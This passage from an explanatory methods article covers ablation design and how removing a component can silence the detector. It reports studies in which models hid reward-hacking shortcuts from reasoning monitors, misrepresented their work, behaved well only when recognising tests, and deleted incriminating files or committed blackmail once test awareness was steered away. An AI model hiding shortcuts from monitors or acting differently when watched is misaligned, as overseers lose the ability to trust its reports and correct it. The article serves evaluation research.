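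When full retraining takes too much compute, the experimenter can remove the part and briefly train the remaining network. The full network should get the same extra training, because otherwise the comparison mixes recovery from the removal with improvement from the extra training. For an agent built from prompts, the equivalent is to take out the planner and rewrite the remaining instructions so that none refers to a plan.

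### When the effect depends on the other modules

An ablation usually removes one module from the full system, but the same module might have a different effect in a smaller system. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five modules: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to solve 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. The best combination was tools, reasoning and reflection, with an accuracy of 0.43, while the agent with all five modules scored 0.24.

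0.43 is probably a little high, because it is the best of 32 results on the same questions and comes from a single run, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Adding memory to the three components in the best combination gave 0.42, and accuracy fell to 0.24 only when planning was added as well.

Liu summarised each module with its Shapley value. Imagine building the agent one module at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the score changes when a given module joins. The Shapley value is the average of those changes:

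$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ modules, $S$ is a set that doesn't contain module $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score of an agent with the modules in $S$. With five modules, each module's value combines 16 comparisons, weighted so that each size of $S$, from zero to four modules, counts equally. The values of all the modules add up to the difference in score between the full agent and the bare one.

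The table compares these values with the effect of adding each module last, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. HotpotQA scores run from 0 to 1 and reflect how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

| Module | Shapley value, GSM8K | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Effect of adding it last, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.194 | +0.177 | +0.183 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.023 | +0.028 | +0.068 |
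| Reflection | +0.065 | +0.004 | 0.000 |
| Memory | +0.015 | −0.016 | −0.044 |
| Planning | −0.057 | −0.029 | −0.003 |

On HotpotQA, the effect of reflection depends on which modules the agent already has. It lowered the score by 0.072 when added to an agent with only tools, and raised it by 0.107 when added to one with planning, tools and reasoning. Reflection still looks irrelevant by either measure, and its Shapley value is close to zero because the gains and losses cancel. On GSM8K, planning has a Shapley value of −0.057, but adding it to the other four modules lowered accuracy by 0.18. An engineer who already has those four needs the second figure to decide whether to add planning.

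The right decisions can be opposite even when the Shapley values are equal. Suppose an agent has two modules and scores 1 if it succeeds at a task and 0 if it fails.

| | Either module is enough | Both modules are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 1 |

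The engineer can safely remove one module in the first case but neither in the second. Interchangeable modules resemble self-repair because removing them one at a time doesn't reveal the value of either.

Liu concludes that the modules' effects are mostly additive, because a model that gives each module a fixed effect explains 91.6% of the variation in the HotpotQA scores. But the presence of tools alone explains about 86%, so the high figure is weak evidence of how the other four modules combine. Adding reasoning to an agent with tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. If these effects were additive, the agent with both would have scored 0.145, but it scored 0.271.

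Liu's tools module also contains the instructions for submitting a final answer, so an agent without it may reach the answer but have no proper way to submit it. Part of the 0.194 value for tools on GSM8K therefore measures access to those instructions. Giving every agent the same way to submit an answer would remove that part.

Liu also ran a sham control, replacing the modules' instructions with meaningless text of the same length. Agents with two real modules averaged 0.198 on HotpotQA, and agents with this padding averaged 0.031. Liu takes this as evidence that the interference comes from the content of the instructions rather than the length of the prompt. But the padded agents did no better than the agent with no modules, which suggests they had lost their tools as well. A better test would keep the tools in both arms and replace only the other modules with padding.

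Interactions also change with the underlying model. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to the tools-only agent lowered its score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but raised it by the same amount with the 70-billion-parameter version. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight combinations that Liu tried scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Experimenters should therefore report which model and which other modules were present in an ablation, and repeat it when either changes. Testing every combination of ten modules would take 1,024 configurations. Experimenters can test fewer by trying each module twice, once by removing it from the full agent and once by adding it to the smallest agent that works, and running more combinations only where the two results disagree.

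## When removal silences the detector

Sometimes a behaviour continues after an ablation, but the experimenter stops seeing it because the removed component was also the detector, as the defibrillator was in the DEFINITE trial. The resulting number is too low but looks ordinary, whereas an undefined measure such as 0/0 may produce a strange result that someone notices. A team that hoped the behaviour would become rarer has little reason to question the low number.

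### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it to look for reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The reasoning is a useful detector as long as the model has no incentive to avoid mentioning shortcuts in it.

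Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty reached the reasoning and created that incentive. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

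Suppose the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and took 11 silently. At the end it would take 126, mentioning 80 and taking 46 silently. The number of mentioned shortcuts would therefore fall by only about 10%, compared with the 61% fall in vocabulary. The vocabulary can fall further because a model that replaces a paragraph about a shortcut with one vague sentence lowers the word count but still mentions the shortcut. A keyword search would have suggested a large improvement and a count of admissions a small one, even though the model took more shortcuts.

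Google also had a comparable run in which the process that applied the pressure no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so models probably don't just write less about shortcuts as training goes on. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the 26% rise in the shortcuts themselves. Training can make a successful shortcut more common whether or not anyone penalises the reasoning, and the steady mentions in the second run don't show how often that model took shortcuts.

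Reasoning can be an incomplete detector even when nobody has penalised it. *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misrepresent their work without any plan to do so in their reasoning. The reasoning typically contains only a statement that they will summarise what they have done.

### Stated awareness, actual awareness and behaviour

The same fault affects research on whether models behave well in safety tests because they recognise the tests. This research involves three quantities. Stated awareness means the model writes that it may be in a test. Actual awareness means the model's internal computation distinguishes a test from ordinary use in a way that can affect what it does. Behaviour is what the model does, such as deleting a file that incriminates it.

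A model's output can change while the fact it describes stays the same. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". Across eight open models, these were more common when the prompt included the chat template, the formatting that marks the turns of a conversation. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that controls the disclaimers. Removing it made them less common, while removing a random direction of the same size had little effect. The models were still language models after the removal, so the missing disclaimers are not evidence about what the models are. They also can't show whether the networks lost the information that they are language models.

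A similar gap exists between recognising a test and mentioning it. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 volunteered its suspicion of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, although both could tell tests from real use when asked.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared stated awareness with the results of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts used by Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, one prompt announces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six open models they tested, the probe separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations with a score above 0.7 (0.5 is chance) at the best layer. But a judging model found no stated awareness in at least 93.9% of each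 model's answers.

The correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's never exceeded 0.19, partly because so few answers mentioned a test. If 6% of answers mention one, even a probe that ranked all of those answers first would reach a correlation of only about 0.41. But random directions did about as well as the probe, and beat it in four of the six models, so the probe was little help in predicting which answers would mention a test. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction still raised the judge's average score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so a direction can change a model's answers without predicting what they normally contain.

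A model's statements can also differ from its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same internal changes while models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks. They found that largely separate directions controlled the answers and the actions. Awareness also does not always improve behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle.

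### Suppressing the representation of a test

An experimenter who worries that a model behaves well only because it recognises tests could discard every run in which the model says it is being tested. As Anthropic points out in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, this works only if the model says so whenever it recognises a test. Suppose that in 100 runs the model says it is being tested in 60, recognises the test silently in 20 and is unaware in 20. If it misbehaves in 10% of the unaware runs and never in the others, discarding the 60 leaves 40 runs, 2 of which contain misbehaviour. The experimenter would report a rate of 5%, half the true rate for an unaware model.

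Anthropic therefore tried to suppress awareness itself. The researchers chose 14 vectors, which are directions in the model's activations. Ten were learned patterns with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. For each vector, the researchers shifted the model's activations in the opposite direction at every token and measured how often the model took a harmful action.

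| Test | Stated awareness, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the invented temptations, all 14 vectors reduced stated awareness, but only some led to harmful actions. Steering away from ten randomly chosen patterns reduced stated awareness less and led to no harmful actions. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4, the earlier model, took harmful actions on about 11% of the same prompts, so the newer model did no worse even when steered.

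One scenario gave the model a chance to delete incriminating files during a maintenance window. Normally it refused, without mentioning that it might be in a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector associated with testing, it deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal, although Anthropic acknowledges that suppressing the vector may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

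The zeros in the last column are harder to interpret. Anthropic counts the unchanged result on financial crimes among the signs that the model is genuinely fairly well aligned. That would follow if the suppression had removed the model's awareness of being tested. But a vector might remove only the model's remarks about a test, leaving it aware of the test and behaving well because of it. In both cases, the experimenter would see less stated awareness and no harmful actions. Anthropic suggests that some of the vectors may relate more to stating awareness than to having it.

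The researchers also looked for silent awareness in 1,000 unsteered runs of an earlier version of the model. Among runs that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the learned patterns predicted which runs contained harmful actions slightly better than chance. This supports the idea that the patterns matter in normal operation, but they explain only a small part of the variation. They also can't be used to check a steered run, because the steering acts on them directly.

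### What control vectors do to the conclusion

A control vector is a sham steering intervention with no intended connection to tests. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute used several when they repeated the steering method on GLM-5, a large open model. Their scenario gave the model a chance to commit blackmail. One control vector was the difference between a sentence about placing a book on the top shelf and one about placing it on the bottom shelf.

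The shelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress awareness. Steering toward "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering toward "top shelf" led to no blackmail and frequent statements that the scenario was a test. So an apparently irrelevant vector can increase mentions of a test and reduce misbehaviour, as researchers would expect awareness to do.

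This could mean that the shelf vector happens to shift awareness. Awareness would then still affect behaviour, but the vector would be a poor control. Or GLM-5 may have been so evenly balanced between the two actions that many disturbances could change its choice. The experimenter can test the first possibility by measuring how far the two vectors overlap, subtracting the shared part from the shelf vector and repeating the experiment. If the shelf vector still changes the rate of blackmail, the second possibility becomes more likely.

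The UK researchers still think the original method probably reveals real effects of awareness, as Smith reports, but they want more evidence before anyone relies on it. Their result doesn't directly contradict the harmless controls in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model, the scenario and the type of control all differed. Ten controls is also a small sample, and even if a quarter of all random patterns could cause harmful actions, there would be a 6% chance that none of the ten did. The researchers matched the controls in size only to the learned patterns, not to the four vectors from contrasting prompts.

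A stronger test would make control vectors from perhaps a hundred unrelated pairs of sentences, match each to the awareness vector in size, steer in both directions and report where the awareness vector ranks among them. It should also cover several strengths, because stronger steering in GLM-5 did not always produce more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. A control that is harmless at one strength may therefore not be harmless at another.

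Checks for general damage need the same care. The UK team confirmed that the steered model could still solve maths problems and call tools. But Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. An experimenter who judges the harm from written actions should also use written answers for some of the damage check.

The UK team took its method from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and later cards have continued this work. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A judging model assigned the scores after an investigator had examined the tested model's internals, so the figure doesn't depend on the tested model saying that it is aware. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic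 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% could include both choices that awareness made safer and choices that it made worse.

### Probes after erasure

A probe can fall silent for purely arithmetical reasons. Let $a$ be a list of activations and $w$ the direction the probe reads, scaled to length 1. The probe's score is $w^\top a$. To erase the direction, the experimenter subtracts the part of $a$ that lies along it:

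$$a' = a - (w^\top a)\,w \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w^\top a' = w^\top a - w^\top a = 0$$

The probe now gives every input the same score, so it can do no better than chance. This would happen whether the network had lost the property completely or still had a perfect copy elsewhere.

Suppose two units are both 1 during a test and both −1 in ordinary use, and the probe reads only the first. Erasing the probe's direction sets the first unit to 0 and leaves the second unchanged. The old probe now performs at chance, but a new one trained on the second unit would be right every time.

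The experimenter should therefore train a fresh probe on the erased activations, but a linear probe can still miss the property. If $w$ is the difference between the average activations in tests and in ordinary use, erasing it makes the two averages equal. Any linear probe, which adds up the activations with fixed weights, then gives both kinds of input the same average score. For example, a unit might be 3 or −3 equally often during tests, and 1 or −1 equally often in ordinary use. Its average is 0 in both cases, but its absolute value distinguishes them perfectly. A probe that can square its inputs would find the property, and so could the network's later layers.

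A probe's result also depends on where it reads. In Nemotron3-49B, the largest model that Heidari and colleagues studied, a probe at the last token scored about 0.8 in the earliest layers and around chance in later ones, although nothing had been erased from the model. When they averaged the probe's score over all the tokens, it could again separate tests from ordinary conversations in the middle layers. After a real erasure, later layers may also rebuild the property from other tokens, so the fresh probes should cover later layers and several positions in the text.

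Silencing a probe may also leave the behaviour unchanged. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates) in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction taken from a probe worked no better than steering along random directions. So after an erasure, the experimenter should test whether the network still acts differently when the property is present, whatever the probes show.

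### Calibrating a second detector

The remedy is to add a second detector that doesn't rely on the part the ablation removes, and to measure its errors while the first detector still works. For shortcuts in code, the first detector might read the model's reasoning and the second might run the finished program on new test cases. Using a second language model to read the same reasoning wouldn't help, because the penalty would silence both detectors.

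Suppose people carefully check 1,000 runs before a penalty reaches the reasoning and 1,000 runs afterwards. The table shows how the first detector performs.

| | Before: detected | Before: not detected | After: detected | After: not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut present | 180 | 20 | 90 | 210 |
| Shortcut absent | 8 | 792 | 7 | 693 |
| All runs | 188 | 812 | 97 | 903 |

Shortcuts rise from 200 to 300, but detections fall by almost half because the detector now catches 30% of shortcuts, down from 90%. Its false alarm rate stays at 1%. An experimenter who relies on the detector sees only the bottom row, where detections fall.

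Let $p$ be the true share of runs with a shortcut, $s$ the share of shortcuts that a detector catches, and $f$ its rate of false alarms. The share of runs it flags is $r = sp + f(1-p)$, which gives

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

With the old error rates, the first detector's 97 flags imply that 9.8% of runs contain a shortcut, but the true figure is 30%. Suppose the second detector catches 80% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of runs without one, both before and after the penalty. It flags 200 runs before and 275 after. The formula then gives $(0.200 - 0.05)/0.75 = 20\%$ and $(0.275 - 0.05)/0.75 = 30\%$, both correct.

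If nobody can check 1,000 runs by hand, the experimenter can calibrate the second detector against the first one's results before the removal. In this example, if their errors are independent, the second detector flags 77% of the runs that the first flags and 6.8% of the rest. With those figures, the formula gives an estimate of 29.5% after the penalty. This works well only because the first detector was accurate. It also helps if the second detector clearly separates shortcuts from clean runs. If it flagged 30% of shortcuts and 20% of clean runs, the formula would multiply any random error in its flag rate by ten.

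The second detector can fail too, because a model under pressure to hide shortcuts may also make the shortcuts in its programs harder to detect. Researchers can test for this by checking a random sample of the runs that neither detector flagged after the removal. With the error rates above, about 6% of those runs would contain a shortcut. If the second detector now caught only 40% of shortcuts, about 16% would.

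The overlap between the detectors can also be used to estimate the total number of shortcuts, including those both missed. After people have confirmed the flagged shortcuts, the first detector has found 90 and the second 240, with 72 found by both. If the two detect shortcuts independently, the estimated total is $90 \times 240 / 72 = 300$. If some shortcuts are easy for both to detect and others are hard for both, the overlap will be larger and this estimate will be too low.

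The experimenter should report both detectors' counts in both arms, with their error rates before the removal. If only the first detector's count falls, that suggests the ablation affected the reporting. If both counts fall, and the sample of unflagged runs contains no more shortcuts than expected, the behaviour has probably become rarer.

A detector of actual awareness is harder to calibrate because nobody can inspect awareness directly. One candidate for a second detector is the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed that the model was aware of being tested when it hadn't said so, and other methods supported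 the finding. The descriptions don't depend on what the model writes, but steering may push the activations off-distribution and make the descriptions unreliable.

An experimenter can create some cases with a known answer by telling the model in the prompt that it is in a test. The model may not believe the statement, but the information is available to it. If the translator detects this information without steering but misses it with steering, either the steering has removed the information or the translator no longer works. Asking the steered model to act on the information, for example by answering in French only if it is in a test, can help show which.
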